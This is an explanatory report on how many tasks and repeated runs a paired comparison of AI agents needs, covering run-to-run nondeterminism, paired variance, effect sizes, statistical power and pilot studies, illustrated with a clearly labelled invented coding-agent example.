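# How many tasks and seeds a paired evaluation of AI agents needs, and what a pilot study can tell

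## What a paired evaluation measures, and for which tasks

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompt, tools and program loop that let it act over several steps, such as reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Developers judge an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. A paired evaluation runs two agents, or one agent with and without some change, on the same tasks and measures the difference in score on each task. The two agents or versions being compared are called conditions A and B.

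Using the same tasks matters because a difference in scores could otherwise come from a difference in task difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of A scoring 50% on this year's exam and B scoring 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier, so the ten-point gap would be better evidence that B is stronger if both had taken the same exam.

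Anyone who plans such a comparison has to decide how many tasks to use and how often to repeat each one. The result is mostly luck if there are too few tasks or repeats, but using too many wastes money, since one attempt by an agent can take hours of computing. One way to decide is to run a small first study, called a pilot, and plan the main study from its estimates.

### Tasks, graders and runs

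A task is one problem with its own starting state and grader, the program or person that scores the result. For a coding agent, the starting state might be a copy of software with a known bug, and the grader might be a set of automated tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from 2026, describes an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but a sound grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The score is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some graders give partial credit.

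A run is one attempt at one task. An agent's success rate on a task is the share of runs it would pass if it attempted the task over and over from the same starting state. These rates differ from task to task, and Anthropic mentions 90% on one and 50% on another as plausible figures. An evaluator can't observe a success rate directly. They see the results of a few runs, often just one, so an agent that passes its only run could still have a success rate of 50%.

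### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time.

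In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports sending an open model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

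The cause is rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one ranks higher. The researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a test on a smaller model. People who run an open model can choose to use such routines, but customers who rent access to a company's model usually can't.

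Small differences in wording grow during an agent's run because the agent reads its own earlier words and acts on them, whereas a different phrase for Feynman's birthplace hardly matters for a chatbot. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) follows two runs of one agent at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a widely used web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. As a result, the agent searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. After the single-file search, it put its patch in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. After the directory search, it found the right place and passed. Tools that respond at different speeds can add further variation.

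How often this changes a result depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks passed in one of two identical runs at temperature 0 and failed in the other. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent built on GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks.

Some of the strongest models no longer allow temperature 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning off. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also rejects the setting. Some providers let users fix a random seed, the number that determines the random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort to repeat the response. In this report, "seed" therefore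 means one independent repeat of a condition on a task, whether or not the random seed can be fixed.

Even where temperature 0 is available, it is a poor way to get steadier scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because it changes what the evaluator is measuring. For example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly might be spread evenly from one third to 1 across a set of questions. At ordinary temperature, the model averages 67%. At temperature 0, the same model scores 75%, because it always gives its likelier answer and so correctly answers the three quarters of questions on which its chance of being right exceeds one half.

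### From a score to an interval

Scores vary because both runs and tasks vary. Statistics has a standard way to express how much that matters, and we can work through a small example from Wang by hand. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B answers 52 of the same 100. Is B better?

The mean of A's scores is 50 divided by 100, or 0.5. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Every score is either 0 or 1, so each lies 0.5 from the mean, and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.5, and measures how far a score typically lies from the mean.

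The standard error is the typical distance of the *mean* from the value it estimates. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions: 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With another 100 questions of the same kind, A's score could easily have been 45 or 55.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. For A that is 50 ± 9.8 points, or roughly 40 to 60. The 95% means that if an evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true success rate. Half the length of the interval is called the half-width, written h, and is 9.8 points here. With uncertainty this large, B's lead of two questions is weak evidence that B is better than A.

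Precision is expensive because of the square root. Halving the half-width to 4.9 points takes 400 questions, four times as many. (Many evaluators compute their intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data in hand, but the same square root governs those too.)

A paired evaluation estimates the average difference between conditions A and B. The planner chooses N, the number of tasks, and K, the number of seeds per task and condition, to bring the interval for that difference to a chosen half-width. The values needed depend on which tasks the claim is about.

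### These tasks, or tasks like these

Whether B beats A on the tasks tested is a different question from whether B beats A on tasks like them. Suppose that in Wang's example each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so that runs do not vary. B is then better than A on these 100 questions, by 52 to 50, with no uncertainty. There is still uncertainty about whether B is better on other questions of the same kind. For such questions, each model's score has a standard error of 5 points, and if the two models' successes are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The interval for the difference is 2 ± 14 points.

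Statisticians call tasks *fixed* when the claim is only about the tasks tested, and *random* when those tasks represent others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), defines a measure for each case. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Both measures describe a single model's score, but the distinction also applies to the difference between two agents.

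The report's evidence comes from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions, and that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, standard deviation over the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the interval is too wide, since it includes variation from the choice of questions, which are fixed in that case. Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. These give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data.

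The two claims need different amounts of data. Miller works through a case in which a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between runs on one question averages 1/6. Only the run variance shrinks when the evaluator repeats runs. From those two figures one can calculate roughly how many tasks it takes to measure a single agent's score with a half-width of 5 points:

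| Runs per task | Tasks needed if tasks are fixed | Tasks needed if tasks are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 384 |
| 2 | 128 | 256 |
| 5 | 51 | 179 |
| 10 | 26 | 154 |

If the tasks are fixed, the evaluation needs about 256 runs in total, however the evaluator divides them between tasks and repeats, because the only source of error is random variation between runs. If the tasks are a random sample, it needs at least about 128 tasks, even with unlimited repeats, because repeating a task improves the estimate for that task but gives no information about tasks outside the sample.

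Real benchmarks can mix the two kinds of variance in different proportions even when their average scores are similar. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of a reasoning benchmark, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator making a claim about similar questions would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table part, and relatively more from extra runs on the logic part.

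Wang thinks the fixed claim is appropriate only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with a published question list, or an attempt on specific unsolved problems. It may also suit the regression suites that Anthropic describes, which check whether an agent still handles the tasks it used to handle. Most comparisons of agents are meant to support a broader claim, because whoever adopts the better agent will use it on tasks that nobody has tested.

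The random claim relies on Miller's assumption that questions come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but people who build benchmarks rarely draw tasks that way. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, for instance from a bug tracker or a support queue. This is sensible for a developer, but such tasks are probably harder than a user's ordinary work. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which failures were picked, but not for the difference between failures and ordinary work. Adding tasks from the same queue will narrow the interval without reducing that difference. "Tasks like these" can therefore only mean tasks that would have been collected in the same way.

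The choice of claim also affects what one run per task can support. For random tasks, one run each is enough for a valid interval, because the spread of scores across tasks reflects both which tasks were drawn and how each run happened to go. For fixed tasks, the evaluator needs to know how much a repeat would differ, and one run per task does not show this. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compares bug-fixing agents in a paired design, and its main experiment ran every configuration once per task. The paper acknowledges that its significance test takes each outcome as given and does not measure variation between repeats. It therefore adds two more runs of both modes of every agent, using one of its two language models.

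### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A team wants to know whether its coding agent does better when it writes a plan before coding. Condition A is the agent with the planning step, and condition B is the same agent without it. The tasks come from four task families, which are groups of tasks of one kind or from one source. A has a success rate of 50% and B of 40%, so the effect, the average difference between them, is 10 percentage points. The team wants a half-width of 5 points, which would give an interval of 10 ± 5, or 5 to 15.

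Before the main study, the team runs a pilot with 10 tasks from each family, 40 in all. It runs each task with 5 seeds under each condition, for a total of 40 × 5 × 2 = 400 runs. For each task, the team subtracts B's mean score from A's to get the paired difference. If A passes four of its five runs on a task and B passes three, the paired difference is 20 points.

The team would use the planning step on code it has not yet seen, so it treats the tasks as random. It therefore can't analyse the 400 runs as 400 independent observations. Miller warns that repeated answers to one question are not independent, and that a standard error computed as if they were will be wrong. For a claim about tasks like these, the pilot provides 40 paired differences.

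## The paired difference and its effect size

The team's pilot gives 40 paired differences, each based on five seeds per condition. The arithmetic is easier to follow with one seed, so suppose for now that the team runs each task once under each condition. Every score is 1 or 0. The paired difference on a task, A's score minus B's, is then 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. In the invented example, these outcomes have the following shares:

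| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 32.5% | 17.5% | 50% |
| A fails | 7.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The average paired difference is 17.5 − 7.5 = 10 points, the same as the gap between the two success rates. Pairing therefore changes only the uncertainty of the estimate.

### The variance of a difference

Take a task on which A's score lies a distance *a* above A's mean and B's score lies a distance *b* above B's mean. The paired difference on that task lies *a* − *b* above its own mean. Its square is *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Averaged over all tasks, *a*² gives the variance of A's scores and *b*² the variance of B's. The average of *ab* is the covariance, which is positive when A tends to do well on the same tasks as B. This gives the formula:

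Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In the example, Var(A) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Var(B) is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which add up to 0.49. If the two results on a task were unrelated, both conditions would pass 50% × 40% = 20% of tasks. In fact they both pass 32.5%, and the excess, 0.125, is the covariance. The variance of the paired difference is therefore 0.49 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.24. Calculating the variance directly gives the same result, because the squared difference is 1 on the 25% of tasks where the results differ and 0 elsewhere, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.10² = 0.24.

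A paired study with a variance of 0.24 needs 369 tasks for a half-width of 5 points. An unpaired study, with separate tasks for A and B, has a variance of 0.49 and needs 753 tasks for each condition. The paired study takes 738 runs and the unpaired one 1,506. An evaluator who runs both conditions on the same 369 tasks but computes the interval as if the tasks were different loses this benefit, and will report a half-width of about 7 points instead of 5.

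### Why shared difficulty helps

Miller splits each score into the agent's success rate on the task and the luck of the particular run. The luck in A's run is independent of the luck in B's, so the covariance between their scores comes entirely from the success rates. It is positive when tasks that are easier for one agent tend to be easier for the other. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

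When the two conditions have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 minus the correlation between their scores. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.) In Miller's example, two models have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller's paper prints 1/9, a reduction of one third, but this appears to be a mistake because the paper's own formula gives 1/12.

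Pairing doesn't help if the covariance is zero, which happens when the agents' strengths are unrelated, or when every task is equally hard and results vary only by chance. Pairing can make the estimated difference less precise if each agent succeeds mainly where the other fails, as two agents specialized in different programming languages might. In each invented case below, A passes 50% of tasks and B passes 40%, so the effect is 10 points.

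| Relation between the results | Only A passes | Only B passes | Variance of the difference | Tasks for a half-width of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B passes only where A does | 10% | 0% | 0.09 | 139 |
| The team's example | 17.5% | 7.5% | 0.24 | 369 |
| Unrelated | 30% | 20% | 0.49 | 753 |
| Opposed | 40% | 30% | 0.69 | 1,061 |

Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and the available data support this. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question-and-answer benchmarks, which gives 40 pairs. For the median pair, an unpaired study would have needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, and the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 across all pairs. The ratio in the team's example, 753 to 369, is about 2. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller,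 but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.)

Developers often publish a standard error for each model but nothing about the pairing. Miller recommends also reporting the correlation between the models' scores, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error. If both models have a standard error of 0.7 points, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.0 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 0.7 points.

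### Sharing the random seed as well

Sharing randomness, like sharing tasks, can make a comparison more precise. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) places this idea in an older literature on "common random numbers", a technique for comparing simulated systems. For language models, it means using the same stream of random numbers to draw both models' tokens. Two models that assign nearly the same probabilities will then usually pick the same token, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Run luck then has a positive covariance too, which further lowers the variance of the difference.

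Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested shared randomness on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. It reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, at a given accuracy, by 40%, and by up to 75% for sufficiently similar models. Very different models showed essentially no correlation, so there was no reduction. On mathematics and programming problems, only sufficiently similar pairs, such as a model and a compressed version of itself, benefited. The method requires control of the sampling software and, in its basic form, models that share a vocabulary of tokens.

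The gain from pairing seeds can be large when the seed fixes much more than word choice. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) used a simulated economy of 100 households to compare government policies learned with and without a universal basic income. The seed determined the starting conditions, the random events and the learning process. Across 22 seeds, the correlation between the two policies' results was above 0.9 for most outcomes. In one comparison, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, and the interval that ignored the pairing ran from −0.097 to 0.018.

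Sharing random numbers between runs helps much less with AI agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the *same* agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. After that, a shared random number selects from different lists of possible tokens in the two runs, so it no longer makes them tend to succeed or fail together. In the invented example, condition A begins with a plan and condition B with code, so the runs diverge almost at once.

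The team can therefore treat A's runs and B's runs on a task as independent. How the team matches A's five runs with B's doesn't matter, because the paired difference uses only the two means. Sharing seeds doesn't make the comparison less precise if the correlation is zero, though Sharma notes that a negative correlation would.

### Effects in points and standardized effects

An effect of 10 points means that the planning step lets the agent complete 10 more tasks in every 100. Psychologists often report a standardized effect instead, which is the effect divided by a standard deviation. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that this lets readers compare studies that measured outcomes on different scales. For paired data, the usual divisor is the standard deviation of the paired differences, and statisticians call the result Cohen's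 *d*z. Software for planning studies, such as G*Power, takes this number as input.

With one seed per task, the standard deviation in the team's example is √0.24, or 0.49, and the standardized effect is 0.10 / 0.49 = 0.20. The standardized effect depends on the number of seeds per task. Of the variance of 0.24, 0.04 comes from real differences between tasks in how much planning helps, and 0.20 comes from luck in individual runs. (The next section explains how to separate them.) Averaging over K seeds divides the 0.20 by K and leaves the 0.04 unchanged.

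| Seeds per task and condition | Effect in points | Standard deviation of the differences | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is "small" and 0.5 is "medium". Lakens describes these labels as arbitrary. They would also be misleading here, because the team could move the same planning step from small to medium just by running it more often.

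The same thing happens in experiments on people, where trials play the role of seeds. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for the standard deviation and applies it to existing data sets. In one, 504 people repeatedly chose cards from four decks, two of which paid better than the others. Counting 40 choices per person instead of 5 halved the number of people needed for the same statistical power, from 400 to 200. The extra choices measured each person's preference more accurately, though people's underlying preferences were the same in both cases.

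Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, points out that more observations per condition raise the correlation between the two conditions' averages. In the team's example, the correlation is 0.51 with one seed and would reach about 0.86 with unlimited seeds, assuming that success rates vary equally under A and B. Repeats therefore also make pairing more valuable. With five seeds, the unpaired variance is about four times the paired variance (0.33 versus 0.08), compared with two times for a single seed.

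A planner who overlooks this can choose far too few tasks. Suppose the team uses the standardized effect of 0.35 from its five-seed pilot to plan a main study with one seed. The number of tasks depends on the square of the standardized effect, so the team will plan for 123 tasks instead of 369, and the half-width will be 8.7 points instead of 5. It is safer to carry over the effect in points and the two parts of the variance, and to recalculate the standard deviation for the new number of seeds.

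### What a paired test can detect

Many planners choose the number of tasks by power instead of half-width. Power is the probability that a significance test detects an effect of a given size. A result is usually called significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5% of the time when the two conditions are equally good.

For pass-or-fail scores, the simplest paired test looks only at tasks that exactly one condition passes. If the conditions are equally good, each such task is equally likely to favour A or B. Five such tasks would all favour the same condition 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A significant result therefore requires at least six such tasks, even if they all favour A. If the team had run each of its 40 pilot tasks only once, it could have expected about seven tasks that only A passed and three that only B passed.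 Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven 34% of the time.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this reasoning to methods for making agents more reliable while they run. Its comparisons used 60 tasks per benchmark, so six disagreements amounted to 10 percentage points. A method that rescued 5% of tasks would have produced a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. The agents made so few correctable errors that even a perfect method could not have gained 10 points. A null result from those 60 tasks therefore gives little evidence about whether the methods work.

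Kotawala, in a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a similar check for leaderboards. The check calculates how many questions a paired test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one on display. If the benchmark has fewer questions than that, the pair is "unresolved". Of the 40 pairs of open models, 11 were unresolved:

| Gap between the models | Pairs | Unresolved |
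|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

This standard is stricter than statistical significance. A gap is significant at about 2 standard errors but resolved only at 2.8, which takes about twice as many questions. For example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The gap was just significant under one version of the test and just short of significance under another. Even if the true gap is 0.46 points, a new study of the same size would have only about an even chance of finding it significant. An unresolved pair may still differ, and the calculation is unreliable for gaps near zero because it uses the observed gap in place of the true one. It worked well for larger gaps. When Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size for three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, the test detected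 the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples.

Large benchmarks can also have too few questions to distinguish models with close scores. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were unresolved. Accounting for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects raised this to six. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that seemed to need only 432 questions to resolve. But most of the gap came from specific subjects, and accounting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

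Kotawala also describes a shortcut that gives about half the required number of questions. The planner takes a sample size from a calculator meant for unpaired studies and multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, one common formula gives 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515, but the correct number is 1,028. The result is too small because 736 reflects the variance of only one condition, whereas a difference includes variance from both. In the team's example, the same mistake would give about 185 tasks instead of 369, and the half-width with 185 tasks would be 7 points.

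Kotawala lists three formulas and tools that lead to this error but doesn't establish how often evaluators make it. A calculator's output also depends on whether the user selects a one-sample or a two-sample test. Users can first check the calculator with an unpaired comparison of 65% with 60%, which needs about 1,470 questions per condition. If the calculator returns 736, it has left out half the variance. Calculating the variance directly from the paired differences avoids the problem.

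### Graded scores

A more informative score can sometimes reduce the number of tasks needed. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks, each a conversation with a simulated user. Their graded score gives more credit for a faster fix. On a task with a five-turn limit, a fix normally scores 1 on the first turn, 0.8 on the second, and so on down to 0.2 on the fifth. An agent that never fixes the bug scores 0. Average scores varied much more across tasks (standard deviation 0.283) than across agents (0.073). Pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that the agents share.

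The researchers also fixed the simulated user's sequence of conversational styles for each task in advance, so every agent faced the same sequence. Unlike a shared seed for generating the agents' own words, this shared randomness remains useful after two runs diverge, because it is tied to the task.

Wu and colleagues then ran a paired test on all 55 pairs of agents, correcting for multiple comparisons. The test found a difference between the agents in 17 pairs using the graded score, but in only 5 using pass or fail, whether they counted fixes on the first turn or by the end of the conversation. Two agents that both fix a bug tie on pass or fail, but their graded scores differ if one fixes it on the second turn and the other on the fourth.

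Part of this gain comes from also measuring speed. GPT-6 Astra fixed the most bugs, 81.9%, but came fourth on the graded score. Claude Opus 5 fixed 80.6% and came first because it needed fewer turns. A significant difference in the graded score may therefore mean that one agent is faster, even if it fixes no more bugs. Such a score would make sense for the team with the planning step if its users care about speed, but the team should choose it before seeing which score favours the plan.

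## Variance between tasks and variance between runs

In the team's example, real differences between tasks contribute 0.04 to the variance of the paired difference (the task variance), and luck in individual runs contributes 0.20 (the run variance). A planner needs an estimate of each, because extra seeds reduce only the run variance.

### How the variance splits

Suppose A passes a certain task 80% of the time and B passes it 60% of the time. The expected paired difference on that task is 0.2, but with one seed the observed difference can only be 1, 0 or −1. Its distance from the overall average of 0.10 has two parts: the gap between the task's expected difference and that average (0.2 − 0.10), and the gap between the observed difference and 0.2, which is due to chance.

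Squaring the distance gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which is twice their product. On any given task the luck averages out to zero, so the cross term does too. What remains is the law of total variance:

Var(A − B) = ω² + s²

Here ω² is the variance of the expected paired difference across tasks, and s² is the variance between repeats on one task, averaged over tasks. A's runs are independent of B's, so their run variances add. A pass-or-fail score with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which gives 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 for the task above. Averaging K seeds divides the run variance by K, so the variance of the paired difference becomes ω² + s²/K.

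### Estimating the two parts

The data form a table with a row for each of N tasks and K scores per condition in each row. The calculation takes five steps:

1. On each task, subtract B's mean score from A's to get the paired difference.
2. On each task, calculate the variance of A's K scores and of B's K scores, dividing by K − 1. For *c* passes in K runs, this equals *c*(K − *c*) / (K(K − 1)).
3. Add the two variances on each task and average the sums over all tasks. This estimates s².
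4. Calculate the variance of the paired differences across tasks, dividing by N − 1.
5. Subtract s²/K from the result of step 4. This estimates ω².

The following eight invented tasks, with five seeds per condition, give the same values as the team's example.

| Task | A's passes | B's passes | Paired difference | A's run variance | B's run variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
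| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.20, which is the estimate of s². The paired differences average 0.10 and have a variance of 0.08. That variance includes luck as well as the task variance, because five seeds don't average out all the luck. On task 6, for example, both conditions might have a true success rate of 20%. Another five seeds could easily give two passes for A and none for B, a paired difference of 0.4 on a task where planning makes no difference. Luck of this kind adds s²/K = 0.20/5 = 0.04 to the variance of the paired differences. Subtracting it leaves a task variance of 0.04.

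The error is larger with fewer seeds. In the team's example, the uncorrected estimate would average 0.14 with two seeds, 0.08 with five and 0.06 with ten. With one seed, the two parts can't be separated.

Adding tasks doesn't help, because every task contributes the same bias. Wang demonstrated this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using two models with 1,000 answers each per problem. Those answers gave nearly exact variances to compare against. Estimates of the paired task variance from five answers per problem were typically off by about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled problems. (Wang's formula divides by K − 1 where step 5 divides by K, because it starts from a within-task variance that divides by K. The result is the same.)

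With few tasks, the subtraction can produce a negative number, which planners usually replace with zero.

Two shortcuts waste information. One matches A's first run with B's first, and so on, and takes the variance of the five differences. On task 6 this gives 0 if the two passes fall in the same position and 0.5 if they don't. Step 3 gives 0.4, the average over all possible matchings.

The other shortcut is to run the whole benchmark K times and look only at the spread of the K overall scores. Bjarnason and colleagues reported results this way for 12 agent configurations, each run ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This shows how far one run can mislead, but overall scores give a less precise estimate of run variance than question-level scores from the same runs. In Wang's simulation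 with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one from question-level scores, so its typical error was about 22 times as large.

### How large the two parts are in practice

Wang measured both parts by comparing every pair of models on the same benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in total. The plots leave out pairs whose scores are so far apart that the better model is obvious.

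Run variance was usually larger than task variance. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from runs, so task variance was less than a quarter of run variance. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from runs, so task variance was about 1/36 of run variance.

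When run variance dominates, averaging over repeats makes a comparison much more sensitive. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
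| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes most of the variance between tasks but leaves the variance between runs. Averaging over runs removes most of the remaining variance, but without pairing it would leave the task variance in place.

Wang also found that the total variance is easy to predict. If two models each have a success rate near *p*, the variance of their paired difference with one run per task is roughly

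Var(A − B) ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)

The rule estimates the variance of the paired difference as the variance of one model's score, which is half the variance in an unpaired comparison. For two agents that each solve about 70% of 500 tasks, this gives a variance of 0.21 and a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 4 points. In the team's example, the rule gives a variance of about 0.25, and the true value is 0.24.

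Wang's explanation assumes that the two models have the same success rate *u* on each question, and that *u* follows a U-shaped distribution, Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*), with many very easy and very hard questions. The paired task variance is then zero, and the run variance is the average of 2*u*(1 − *u*), which equals *p*(1 − *p*).

The rule often holds even when these assumptions fail. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, run variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and task variance was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. The rule works whenever the correlation between two equally good models' single-run scores is near 0.5, because pairing then halves the variance. Kotawala's median ratio of 2.15 between unpaired and paired sample sizes points to a similar correlation. A planner can therefore guess the total without a pilot, but can't tell from the rule how much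 of it is run variance.

Wang lists several exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, question difficulty barely affects models that score near chance, so pairing removes little variance and leaves it closer to the unpaired value of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Two SWE-bench Verified entries from a system called SWE-Fixer were outliers because they differed by a deterministic filter rather than a fresh set of answers. Llama models had unusually low variance between runs on one piece of serving software, probably because of faulty settings. All of Wang's benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of score.

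### Why one agent's score looks different

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, seem to contradict Wang. They ran agents 64 times on each question and reported the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is task variance divided by the sum of task variance and run variance. An ICC of 1 means that repeats always give the same score, and 0 means that all the variation is luck. Their results on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that often require tools, were as follows:

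| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, both with web search. Six other configurations fell in between. Task variance was therefore larger than run variance in almost every configuration, whereas Wang usually found the opposite.

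Both findings can be true because they describe different quantities. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of one agent's score, and Wang split the variance of a difference between two. The team's example shows how the balance shifts:

| | Task variance | Run variance | Total | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 60% |
| B's score | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 58% |
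| Paired difference | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 17% |

The two run variances add up to 0.20. The task variances add up to 0.29, but mostly the same tasks are hard for A and B, so subtracting twice their covariance of 0.125 leaves 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04.

If both agents have an ICC of 0.60, run variance dominates when the correlation between their per-task success rates exceeds one third. With an ICC of 0.75, the correlation has to exceed two thirds. Versions of one agent should usually pass that threshold, but two agents with different strengths might not.

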